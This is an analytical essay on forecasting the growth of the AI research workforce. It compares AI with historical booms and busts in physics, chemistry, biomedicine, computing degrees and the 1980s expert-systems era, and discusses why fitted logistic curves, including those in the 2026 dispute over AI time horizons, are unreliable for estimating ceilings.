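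Training takes years, which made the overshoot worse. Students who enrolled at the height of the boom graduated when there were too few jobs for them. Economists describe this with the "cobweb" model, in which high wages attract students, who graduate years later and cause a glut, and low wages then put off the next cohort. Kaiser prefers to compare it to a speculative bubble, because hype about shortages did so much to attract the money. Neither account yields reliable forecasts, and Kaiser quotes a National Research Council panel which found that models of the supply and demand for scientists had never produced accurate ones.

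Doctorates in other fields fell too, but not as far. By 1980 they were 31% below their peak in chemistry and 42% below in mathematics, but only 8% below across all subjects. In Britain, physics doctorates grew no faster than other doctorates in the decade after Sputnik, so the boom in physics owed more to American policy than to the subject itself.

Physics doctorates rose again in the 1980s, when President Reagan increased defence spending and the National Science Foundation predicted a shortfall of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. They fell again after the Cold War ended, and by 2002 they were 26% below their 1990s peak. *Roster of Physics Departments with Enrollment and Degree Data, 2012* (Nicholson and Mulvey, 2013) reports 1,762 doctorates in 2012, up 62% from the recent low. *Roster of Physics Departments with Enrollment and Degree Data, 2025* (Mulvey, 2026) reports 2,067 in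 2024–25, the most ever. That is only about 30% more than in 1970, or average growth of 0.5% a year.

The record may not last, because first-year graduate enrolment fell 7% in autumn 2025, and most students in that year's intake would graduate in the early 2030s. APS News' *Enrollment in US physics graduate programs declined in fall 2025* (2026) reports that departments most often blamed lost or uncertain federal funding. Visas also played a part. Over half of the departments surveyed had at least one student who accepted a place and did not turn up, and 88% of these students were not US citizens. Since non-citizens earn 45% of US physics doctorates, the supply of new physicists depends on immigration policy as well as funding.

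### Physics papers after the bust

The number of physics papers kept rising while the number of new American physics doctorates fell by about 40%, but it rose more slowly than before. *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises physics papers from around the world, published about 4,000 abstracts in 1948 and more than 84,000 in 1971. Hecht puts the growth at 12% a year from 1945 to 1971 and at about 3% a year from then until 1999.

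The difference between the total number of physicists and the number trained each year explains much of this. American universities awarded about 24,000 physics doctorates between 1945 and 1975. Adding 1,000 a year to a group of that size still enlarges it by about 4% a year, not counting departures, and few of its members were old enough to retire. Some did leave physics, often for the growing computer industry. Physicists in other countries also kept publishing, and journals from outside the United States and the Soviet Union supplied about half of the abstracts in the 1950s and 1960s.

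A narrower measure would have led to a different answer. Submissions to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, nearly tripled between 1955 and 1968, then fell in 1970 and stayed flat for the rest of the decade. Its editors had planned for the growth to continue, and in 1970 they split it into four journals.

Fitting one growth rate to the whole period hides the slowdown. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) fitted a single exponential to physics abstracts in another database from 1950 to 2011 and found a doubling time of about 16 years. In the *Physics Abstracts* series, the number of abstracts doubled every six years before 1971 and every 23 years after it. A forecast that assumed a 16-year doubling time would have been too low in the first period and too high in the second.

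Counts of working physicists are harder to find. *Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019) identified 135,877 people who had published at least five classified physics papers between 1985 and 2015. This total is also cumulative, but the census does show which subfields physicists entered. In 1985, condensed matter physics, which studies solids and liquids, attracted the largest share of physicists entering a subfield. After 2010, its share was below 5%, while astrophysics attracted more than 27% and interdisciplinary physics more than 20%.

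Most people entering these two growing subfields were already physicists. Only 3% of physicists began their careers in astrophysics and 4% in interdisciplinary physics, and those who moved in typically did so six or seven years after they started publishing. A subfield can therefore grow very quickly for a while even if the total number of physicists doesn't grow.

The census also shows why papers per person can mislead. In high-energy physics, the average researcher's yearly paper count rose tenfold over the period because large experiments put hundreds of names on each paper. When Battiston and colleagues divided by team size, they found that output per physicist had fallen in every subfield.

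### Two centuries of new compounds

The longest record for chemistry counts substances instead of people. A 2019 *PNAS* article by Eugenio Llanos and colleagues traced the new compounds that chemists had reported each year since 1800. Restrepo, who worked on that study, gives its main result in *Chemical space* (2022) as a doubling every 16 years, or growth of 4.4% a year.

Other studies find somewhat different rates. Joachim Schummer searched printed handbooks by hand in the 1990s and found that the number of known substances had grown 5.5% a year since 1800. Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues looked only at organic compounds and found growth of 8.3% a year from 1850 to 1900, then 4.4% until 2004. The growth rate for organic compounds thus roughly halved around 1900 and stayed at the lower level for a century.

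The world wars interrupted this growth without ending it. According to SciPod (2021), a summary of the *PNAS* article, the First World War set the output of new compounds back by 37 years and the Second by 16. With a doubling time of 16 years, these setbacks amount to falls of about 80% and 50%. Both are at least as large as the drop in American physics doctorates in the 1970s, yet neither is visible in the long-run growth rate. A forecast of saturation in 1918 would have been wrong, even though the case for it was much stronger then than it has been at any time since.

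Chemistry has not levelled off, partly because chemists cannot run out of compounds to make. Restrepo cites an estimate of 10^200 possible small organic molecules, far more than there are atoms in the universe. NFDI4Chem, a German chemistry-data project, published his calculation that making them all at the present rate of growth would take another 10,300 years. The supply of possible compounds therefore does not limit chemistry's growth, but this does not explain where the chemists and the money came from.

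The work is also easy to repeat. *Spaces of mathematical chemistry* describes the usual method, in which chemists combine a familiar starting material, such as acetic anhydride, with a new substance. Chemists can then use each new compound in further reactions, so they can keep adding compounds without finding a new kind of chemistry each time. Restrepo dates the dominance of this approach to about 1900, when growth in organic compounds also slowed.

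New countries have also supplied more of the effort. Chemistry World's *China dominates the discovery of new chemicals and reactions* reports that China now accounts for over 40% of newly reported chemicals, thanks to heavy investment in research. This helps explain how the world total kept growing after American chemistry doctorates fell by 31% in the 1970s. The global curve looks smooth because national booms end at different times.

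The steady growth in new compounds is a good guide to how much work chemists do, but a weaker guide to how much they learn. The OECD essay measures a field's breadth by counting the distinct phrases in a sample of 10,000 from its paper titles. By that measure, science as a whole has broadened only linearly since 1900, while the number of papers has grown exponentially, and chemistry appears to have stopped broadening.

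### What the two fields imply for AI

| Measure | Fastest growth | How long it lasted | Later growth | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US physics doctorates | 12% a year | 10 years (1960–1970) | Down 47% by 1980; 0.5% a year from 1970 to 2025 | Military funding, the draft and a lack of jobs |
| Physics abstracts, worldwide | 12% a year | 26 years (1945–1971) | 3% a year to 1999 | Probably the same cuts, partly offset by other countries |
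| Known organic compounds | 8.3% a year | 50 years (1850–1900) | 4.4% a year to 2004 | Unclear; chemists came to rely on familiar reactions |

The table leaves out the 50% growth of 1945–1951, which was mostly recovery from the war. Excluding that period, neither field comes close to AI's recent pace. The number of papers at the five leading AI conferences has grown by about 30% a year, and the number of staff at the frontier companies has grown even faster. Only the broadest count of AI papers has grown at a rate typical of other sciences.

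The long-run rate of 4% to 5% is a poor forecast for the next few years because AI research is small and well funded, and can draw on much larger fields around it. It is more useful as a guide to where growth might settle once those advantages run out. Anyone who forecasts that the research workforce will grow by 30% a year for several decades would need to explain why AI should be so unlike every earlier field.

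Academic physics depended almost entirely on one funder, and it shrank when that funder's priorities changed. Frontier AI research depends on a handful of companies and their investors, so hiring could end long before talent runs out if they lose confidence. Companies can also react faster than universities did, because they hire experienced engineers and don't have to wait five or six years for someone to finish a doctorate. That should make both the boom and any bust more abrupt.

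We can't use physics or chemistry to predict when the AI research workforce will stop growing. Their fast growth lasted 10 years by one measure and 50 by another, and political events determined much of the timing. The two fields are also a small sample, biased toward large, successful sciences, because two centuries of statistics rarely exist for fields that stalled early.

For a ten-year forecast, it is worth putting more effort into estimating when growth will slow than into estimating the exact rate afterwards. Suppose the frontier companies employ 10,000 researchers and the number is growing by 40% a year. If that continued for ten years, they would employ 289,000. If growth fell to 10% after five years, the same fourfold drop as in physics abstracts, they would employ 87,000. A fall to 5%, the rate for science as a whole, would give 69,000, about a fifth lower. But if growth fell to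 10% after three years instead of five, the total would be 53,000.

The most useful evidence from physics on timing comes from the job market, where applicants outnumbered openings by nearly four to one in 1968, three years before doctorates peaked. The equivalent warning for AI would be research openings falling at several frontier companies at once, along with pay for new hires. Fewer openings alone would be ambiguous, since automation could also explain them.

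## Comparison cases: genomics and computing

Genomics and computing are younger fields than physics and chemistry. Like AI, both depend on machinery that keeps getting cheaper, and both have had sudden surges in funding. The history of computing includes an earlier AI boom, which collapsed in the late 1980s.

### Genomics spread into the rest of biology

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all of human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. Sequencing one human genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by the mid-2010s. Once it was that cheap, cancer researchers, ecologists, plant breeders and even archaeologists began using it. Most of them kept studying their own subjects, such as tumours or old bones, with a better tool, and did not become genomics researchers in any useful sense.

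This makes it hard to say whether genomics ever levelled off, because a count of "genomics" papers or authors mostly measures how far the tool has spread. Suppose 5,000 specialists were developing sequencing methods in 2003 and their number grew by 5% a year, while the share of 200,000 other biologists who used sequencing rose from 2% to 40% over 15 years and then stopped rising. A count that included everyone would grow from 9,000 to about 90,000, or nearly 17% a year, and then slow to less than 1% a year. That would look like saturation, even though the number of specialists was still growing by 5% a year.

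Genomics is therefore more useful as a warning about labels than as a guide to how long a boom lasts. As scientists in other fields adopt AI, it faces the same problem. Biomedical research as a whole is a more useful case for studying workforce growth, partly because its main American funder keeps detailed records of who applies for money and who gets it.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress doubled the budget of that funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. The increase surprised biomedical scientists, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. They were already used to growth. The budget grew about 9% a year from 1970 to 1998 and close to 15% a year during the doubling, according to *The writing on the wall*, which describes the field as "addicted to expansion".

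*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that the budget then rose 3% in 2004, 2.2% in 2005 and not at all in the next two years. Research costs kept rising, so by 2007 the budget bought about 11% less research than at its peak. *Research Funding* gives the loss as 25% by 2015.

The table adds up Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for the R01, the standard NIH grant that lets a scientist run a laboratory.

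| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People applying | 17,100 | 20,000 | 22,900 |
| Applications | 20,500 | 24,700 | 29,200 |
| Grants awarded | 6,300 | 7,500 | 6,100 |
| Success rate, never funded before | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Doubling the budget increased the number of applicants by only 17%, though the budget rose by 66% even after adjusting for inflation in research costs. Much of the money went into larger grants, with the average new award growing from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. Over the doubling period, the number of senior life-science faculty rose by 13% and the number of postdocs, researchers with doctorates in temporary posts, by 18%. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that if the supply of scientists can't respond quickly, extra money raises their pay more than it raises the amount of research.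 Anyone who infers the growth of the AI workforce from the growth of AI investment therefore risks overestimating it, because investment can also raise pay and a good deal of it is spent on chips.

The number of applicants also grew faster after the boom than during it, by 4.6% a year compared with 3.2%. Some were established scientists who had failed to renew a grant and now had to apply every year. Others had trained while money was plentiful but entered the market after the boom had ended. A forecaster counting applicants in 2006 would have thought the field was thriving, even though success rates had been falling for three years.

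Trainees did worst. The life sciences had 0.54 postdocs per tenured academic in 1987 and 0.77 in 1999. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of the larger group in the 2000s to do so. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Most of that rise came before the doubling or had other causes, and Freeman and Van Reenen treat it as a long-run trend that the extra money did not reverse.

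They explain the bust with a simple equation for the number of working scientists:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Here K is the number of scientists (not a ceiling), I is the number of recruits in a year, and δ is the share of scientists who leave each year. Suppose a field has 10,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so 500 recruits a year keep it level. If it expands to 15,000 over five years, it needs 1,500 recruits in the first year and 1,700 in the fifth. Once it reaches 15,000, it needs only 750 a year to stay there. Recruitment falls by 56% although the workforce never shrinks. Spreading the same expansion over ten years reduces the fall to 39%.

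The equation also explains much of the fall in physics doctorates in the 1970s, since doctorates count new recruits to the field. Similarly, a sudden fall in AI research hiring would be consistent with a workforce that had stopped growing but was not shrinking.

Biomedicine took a long time to adjust. In 2014 Bruce Alberts and three other senior biologists attributed its troubles to the assumption that it would keep growing rapidly forever. Spurgeon (2019), in *mSphere of Influence*, recalls that their article caused a stir among scientists. Rosbash (2016), in *Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms*, still saw too many researchers competing for too little money 13 years after the doubling of the NIH budget ended.

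### Booms and busts in computing degrees

One funder largely determined how fast biomedicine grew, but in computing students have had more influence, and they respond to news about jobs. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. That is growth of 20% a year. US Department of Education counts show a peak of about 42,000 in 1986 and a fall of more than 40% by the mid-1990s. A second boom, during the dot-com years, raised the number to nearly 60,000 in 2004, and it fell by more than a third over the next five years.

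The second peak came four years after internet shares crashed, a training lag like the one in physics. The lag was even longer for doctorates. In the Taulbee survey, which covers departments in the United States and Canada that award computing doctorates, the number of doctorates rose from about 850 in 2002 to nearly 1,900 in 2008, while bachelor's degrees were falling. Counts of bachelor's degrees are therefore a poor proxy for the number of new researchers, although they are the easiest figures to find.

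In a third boom, the number of bachelor's degrees awarded in computer and information sciences grew 9% a year, from 51,696 in 2013–14 to 112,720 in 2022–23, according to Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%*. This boom may now be ending. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* compares students who started in 2025–26 with those who started in 2024–25, and degrees awarded in 2024–25 with those awarded in 2023–24.

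| Computer science | New students | Degrees awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | −12.9% | +12.8% |
| Master's | −10.3% | Slight fall |
| Doctorate | −15.0% | +16.1% |

Bachelor's degrees and doctorates both reached records in the year before new enrolments fell. The Computing Research Association counted 1,351 computer science doctorates, up by half in five years, in the 63 departments that its survey follows over time. The same departments enrolled 1,446 new doctoral students, 16% fewer than in 2021. Most of the new students will finish around 2030 or 2031, so the number of doctorates could stay high until then.

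The fall in doctoral enrolment more likely reflects a shortage of places, funding or visas than a lack of interest. Applications for computing doctorates rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, though some of the increase may come from people applying to more departments each, just as resubmitted papers inflate conference submissions. Students from abroad make up at least 64% of new computer science doctoral students in the survey.

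Undergraduate interest in computer science does seem to have weakened. Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* reports that enrolment in the subject at four-year colleges fell 8.1% in autumn 2025, the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020. But some students have only switched to computing degrees with different names. TechSpot describes a University of California campus where about one in five applications to the computer science department are for a new AI degree. The Computing Research Association, using a different sample of departments, found that the number of new bachelor's students across all computing subjects rose 1.2%.

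### The collapse of the 1980s AI boom

AI has already had one boom and bust. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s, though popular histories often place an earlier bust in that decade.

The 1980s boom was in expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC said that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Startups multiplied, large companies set up AI groups, and governments that were worried about Japan's computing plans put in public money. By 1984, according to Communications of the ACM, a few months' experience in AI was enough to get a well-paid job.

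That summer Drew McDermott of Yale told a conference panel, later printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), that experienced researchers felt a "deep unease". His worst case was that within five years the startups would fail, funding would disappear and everyone would rename their projects. Much of this happened. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave up its main effort to build a self-driving vehicle. Companies found that systems meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. Few other companies could afford that, partly because a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

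Conference attendance gives a rough measure of the size of the bust. The main American meeting, run by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), drew about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors in 1986, according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. Clancey and Mazzetti, in *AAAI News*, give 5,588 paid attendees but only 96 exhibitors for 1988. So companies selling AI products had begun to leave while attendance at this meeting held up. Across all AI conferences, attendance peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in *Communications of the ACM*.

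The association's accounts suggest that its commercial side shrank much faster than its membership. Gross profit on exhibits fell 97%, from $380,086 in 1987 to $11,093 in 1992, and gross profit on tutorials fell from $594,434 to $87,283. In its minutes, AAAI (1993) blamed the loss of exhibitors on industry turning to other areas, and noted that membership had fallen for two years. Dividing membership income by the standard fee, which rose from $25 to $40, suggests at least 12,800 members in 1987 and about 11,200 in 1992, a fall of perhaps an eighth. This estimate is rough because students paid less and foreign members paid more.

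The difference makes sense given who attended. Research scientists made up 14% of attendees at the 1988 conference, and professors, deans and teachers another 8%. Many of the rest were engineers, managers and programmers whose employers were trying out the technology. When those employers lost interest, attendance could fall sharply without many researchers leaving the field. Communications of the ACM found no evidence that established AI academics moved to other areas in large numbers. But grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs. In a 1992 online discussion, one participant complained that there was almost no recruiting at recent AAAI conferences, and Desimone (1992) suggested in reply that many more people now had AI experience. This is only testimony, but the situation it describes resembles the glut of physicists around 1970.

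Many researchers also worked under other names, as McDermott had predicted. Rule-based programs came to be called "business logic". IBM's statistical work on speech recognition had never been called AI, and researchers in neural networks, the basis of today's models, preferred to call their field machine learning. Their conference, NeurIPS, began in 1987 and was much larger than AAAI's by the 2010s. AAAI's attendance reached a record of 10,000 in January 2026, according to *Is there a future for large AI conferences?* (2026). That is less than twice the 1988 figure, or growth of about 1.6% a year. A forecaster who followed only AAAI's conference would have missed most of the growth of modern AI.

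The bust was also less international than English-language histories suggest. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Choosing among the comparison cases

| Case | Length of fast growth | Main cause of the slowdown | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US physics doctorates | 10 years | Money and jobs | A fall of nearly half |
| Known organic compounds | 50 years | Unclear | A century of slower growth |
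| NIH budget | 5 years | Money | Twelve flat years |
| Genomics | No clear end | Relabelling | Sequencing became an ordinary tool |
| US computing bachelor's degrees | 15 years, then about 8 | Probably jobs | Falls of over 40% and over a third |
| AI in the 1980s | About 7 years | Money, with some relabelling | 25 years to regain peak attendance |

None of these fields clearly slowed because researchers ran out of problems. Expert systems come closest, since the method had technical limits, but AI had plenty of other methods. The limits hurt the workforce because customers stopped paying. Ideas in AI may well get harder to find, which would slow progress, but these cases give little reason to expect that companies would stop hiring while money is available.

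The cause also determines which warning signs are useful. If the likely cause is money, investment and the number of companies buying the technology are the signs to watch, since exhibitors left AI conferences before attendance fell. If it is a shortage of jobs, applicants per opening is a better guide, as it was in physics. Relabelling is easiest to detect by following the same people over time, because the field has not shrunk if they are still doing similar work under another name.

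The choice of comparison case can change a forecast severalfold. In the earlier example, the frontier companies now employ 10,000 researchers, and the number grows by 40% a year during the boom and 10% afterwards. Suppose the boom began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

| If AI's boom lasts as long as | It ends in | Researchers in late 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| The NIH doubling (5 years) | 2027 | 33,000 |
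| The 1980s AI boom (7 years) | 2029 | 53,000 |
| The boom in physics doctorates (10 years) | 2032 | 110,000 |
| The first boom in computing degrees (15 years) | 2037 | 289,000 |

The forecast depends as much on the starting date as on the comparison case. Many people date the present boom to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Counting from 2012, AI has already outlasted the first three cases, and a boom as long as the one in computing degrees would end in 2027 instead of the 2037 we get by counting from ChatGPT. The number of papers at the five leading conferences was already growing by about 50% a year in 2018 and 2019, which gives some support to a start before ChatGPT. Forecasters should choose the date by the same rule in every field, such as the first year in which growth clearly sped up, and should apply that rule to the quantity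 they are forecasting.

The 10% growth assumed after the boom may also be too high. If the workforce shrank by 5% a year from late 2029, it would number about 19,000 in 2036, roughly a third of the figure in the table. For physics and chemistry, the timing of the slowdown mattered more than the growth rate afterwards, but that no longer holds if the workforce could shrink.

The 1980s AI boom probably deserves more weight than its age suggests, because expert-systems firms, like today's frontier companies, depended on investors and customers who could change their minds within a year or two. The main difference is that customers now pay far more. Anthropic's revenue exceeds $6.6 million per employee, whereas most buyers of expert systems never got them to work well enough to keep. That is a reason to expect a longer boom this time, but not one that lasts decades.

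To combine the four cases in the table, a forecaster might guess at weights of, for example, 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. The median boom then lasts ten years and ends in 2032, close to Todd's estimate of the early 2030s. The average workforce in 2036 is about 121,000, and nearly half of that comes from the 20% chance of a 15-year boom. Because the average depends heavily on the weight given to this longest case, the median of 110,000 is better to report, along with the full range.

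## Fitting a growth curve to AI research

AI's boom could end next year or well into the 2030s, depending on the comparison case and the starting date. It is hard to narrow this range by fitting a curve to AI's own record and seeing where it levels off, because the early part of a logistic curve contains plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling.

### The exponential and logistic formulas

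Exponential growth from a starting size N₀ at a rate r follows

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

where t is the time in years and e is about 2.718. The logistic curve adds a ceiling, K:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

The logistic curve's growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − N/K). While N is far below K, 1 − N/K is close to 1, so the logistic and exponential formulas give nearly the same numbers.

Suppose a field has size 1 today and an initial rate of 0.5 a year, which compounds to about 65% a year.

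| Ceiling | Growth rate today | Size after 5 years | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 11 | 60 |
| None (exponential) | 0.5 | 12 | 148 |

After ten years, the largest of these fields is sixteen times the size of the smallest. Yet today's growth rates in the two logistic cases differ by only a tenth, and past growth rates do little to distinguish them. Over the previous five years, the field with a ceiling of 10 would have grown by an average of 62% a year and the other two by 65%. A change in how a database records papers can shift a measured growth rate by about three percentage points, as much as the difference between these fields.

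Plotting each year's growth rate against the size of the field turns a logistic curve into a straight line, which starts at the initial growth rate, r, and reaches zero at the field's maximum size, K. In a young field, all the points lie near the start of the line, so a small error in its slope causes a large error in the estimate of K.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that data from before the midpoint of a sigmoid (any S-shaped curve, including the logistic) depend strongly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling. After the midpoint, the reverse is true. In a test on simulated data, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the observations stopped partway up the curve. A study of growing cell clusters, *Geometric analysis enables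 biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, found that early data show only that the ceiling is higher than the size already reached.

All of this assumes that growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues also describe a curve that is exponential up to half its ceiling and slows only after that. Before the halfway point, even perfect data would contain no information about the ceiling. The AI workforce could plausibly grow this way. Companies might hire as fast as they liked until qualified applicants ran short, and no one could predict the slowdown from earlier headcounts.

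Fitted curves also err in a predictable direction. They tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Forecasters have repeatedly used such curves to announce an imminent peak in world oil production. A paper from July 2020 forecast a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but a year later the count was at least ten times that. Price, too, suspected that the slowdown in science had begun in his own time. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound.

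Knowing the growth rate from other sources can help a forecaster estimate the ceiling. In one simulation, the true ceiling was 1 and the forecaster saw five noisy points from the lower part of the curve. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the simulation ruled out ceilings above 2 from the start, and the ceilings it allowed averaged 1, the true value. Nobody has a comparable limit for the number of AI researchers.

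### Alternatives to a single logistic curve

A piecewise growth model fits a separate exponential to each period, as Bornmann and colleagues did with their long record of scientific papers. It suits fields like physics and biomedicine, where growth changed abruptly when funding did. But a new period can be identified only several years after it starts, and the model doesn't predict when the next one will begin.

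A second option is a series of logistic waves, each with its own ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that the air speed record rose this way, with each type of engine approaching its limit before a better one replaced it. AI's move from expert systems to neural networks looks similar. But a forecast can cover only the waves that have already begun, and if growth continues past the predicted ceiling, the forecaster can always say that a new wave has started.

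Epidemic-style models treat research as something people catch from one another, as when a supervisor trains students who later train their own. Suppose a pool of P people could do AI research. At first each researcher recruits b others a year, and recruitment slows as fewer people remain outside the field. Each year a share d of researchers leave and return to the pool. The workforce then follows a logistic curve with

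r = b − d and K = P × (1 − d/b)

With a pool of 100,000, a recruitment rate of 0.6 and a departure rate of 0.1, the initial growth rate is 0.5 and the ceiling is about 83,000. Lowering the recruitment rate to 0.3 reduces the ceiling to about 67,000, even with the same pool. Other versions add a training period or let people leave for good, in which case the field can shrink after its peak.

These models are attractive because a forecaster can measure some of their parts separately, such as how long training takes and how many people leave each year. They suit universities better than frontier companies, whose recruitment depends more on money than on personal contact. The ceiling on growth is also still hard to estimate. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) tested what can be learned from case counts using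 a standard epidemic model. The initial growth rate and the timing of the peak were much easier to estimate than the final size of the outbreak. In a model of AI research, that final size corresponds to the number of people who ever join the field.

### Fits to papers, topics and ideas

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to fit a curve to AI's growth. It fits a logistic curve to the cumulative number of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023. The curve has a ceiling of about 389,000 papers and a midpoint in late 2024. The paper also fits three successive waves to a list of well-known AI systems going back to 1950, and the midpoint of the latest wave is also in 2024. It concludes that this wave will fade between about 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental theoretical breakthrough.

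Both midpoints fall within two years of the last data point, which is where a misleading fit would put them. The fading date is when the curve has covered about 97% of the distance to its ceiling. It depends on the curve's midpoint and width, so any error in the midpoint carries over to it. The close fit to the list of systems is weak evidence, because cumulative totals are always smooth and the three-wave formula has ten adjustable numbers.

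The curve for papers already looks wrong. It implies that the number of new papers would grow by about 5% in 2025 and not at all in 2026, whereas the five leading conferences accepted 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. For language research, Jin and colleagues put the curve's midpoint in early 2022, before ChatGPT. That curve implies about 3,100 new arXiv papers in 2025, but the five conferences alone accepted 3,720 papers on language models that year. Although some of those belong under other subjects, such as computer vision, the curve's ceiling is very likely too low.

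The ceilings for the eight separate subjects add up to about 274,000 papers, 115,000 fewer than the ceiling for the total. Papers outside the eight subjects may explain part of the gap. Fitting curves to the subjects as well as the total is still an easy way to check how much a ceiling depends on the choice of series.

In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022), Singh, Barme and colleagues sorted 1.46 million arXiv articles published up to 2018 into 175 fields, using the subject tags that authors choose. They found a common pattern of rise and fall. A Gumbel distribution, which rises faster than it falls, fitted 66 of the 72 fields they tested.

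The other 103 fields did not meet the conditions for the test. One condition was that a field's peak had to be at least three years from either end of the data, which excluded any field still rising. The study therefore describes how fields decline after they peak, but can't show that all fields decline.

Singh and colleagues also measured each field's share of arXiv, not its number of articles. arXiv as a whole was doubling every six years, or growing about 12% a year, so a field could lose half its share in six years and still publish as many articles as before. The average number of authors per article also rose, from two in a field's earliest stage to 4.5 in its last. A field in "late decay" could therefore easily have more people than it had at its peak.

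The shape of their Gumbel curve is still useful. Only 37% of the final total comes before the point of fastest growth, compared with half on a logistic curve. A forecaster who correctly identified that point but assumed a logistic curve would double the total so far and get an estimate about a quarter too low.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) applies the logistic curve to ideas. It covers 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treats each distinct noun as an idea. A noun counts as stable if it appears in at least ten papers in one year and at least ten in the next, and as dead after three years without being stable. The paper fits one curve to the number of active ideas before AlexNet in 2012, another from 2012 to 2017, and a third after the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's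 language models depend.

Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of active ideas later dropped below the fitted curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues argue that each cycle saturates earlier than the last because researchers crowd into the winning approach and neglect the variety that would produce the next one. They also see the start of a downturn since 2022, but say they have too few years of data to be sure.

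The evidence for a shortening cycle is weak. The curve has six adjustable numbers, including the date when decline begins, and the middle cycle has only about six yearly observations, so the curve would fit almost any series. The latest years are also less reliable. A noun can count as stable in 2024 only if it appears often enough in 2025, and the data come from a December 2025 copy of the database. Once later papers are added, some ideas that now appear dead could count as live.

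The AI research workforce could keep growing even if ideas are running out. In the same data, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, and more than half of all moves between subfields were into AI. If Lu and colleagues are right, a forecast should assume less output per researcher, not fewer researchers. They also expect their ceiling to hold only until the next breakthrough raises it.

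### The dispute over AI time horizons

The same statistical problem caused a public dispute in 2026, and new data soon made it possible to test one side's curve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

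Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's time-horizon figures for 15 leading models and found that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but put the midpoint far in the future. The results differ partly because the two groups measured errors differently. METR used the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counted equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues used the time horizon itself, so the few most recent models, with by far the longest horizons, largely determined the curve.

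Ge and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a slowdown. They split progress into two waves, the first from larger base models and the second from training models to reason step by step, and estimated that the second would pass its midpoint in June 2026. They showed mathematically that several such waves multiplied together can look like continuous exponential growth until the last one runs out. They did not present this as a firm forecast, and they accepted that the data alone could not rule out either a slowdown or continued exponential growth.

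Their paper appeared in early February. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model's result was far off the sigmoid. By March, Cotra (2026) was reporting in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

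The June 2025 midpoint was wrong, but the exponential may still not hold for the next five years. The shape of the curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Paper counts have a similar weakness, since AI tools can make them grow faster without any increase in the number of researchers.

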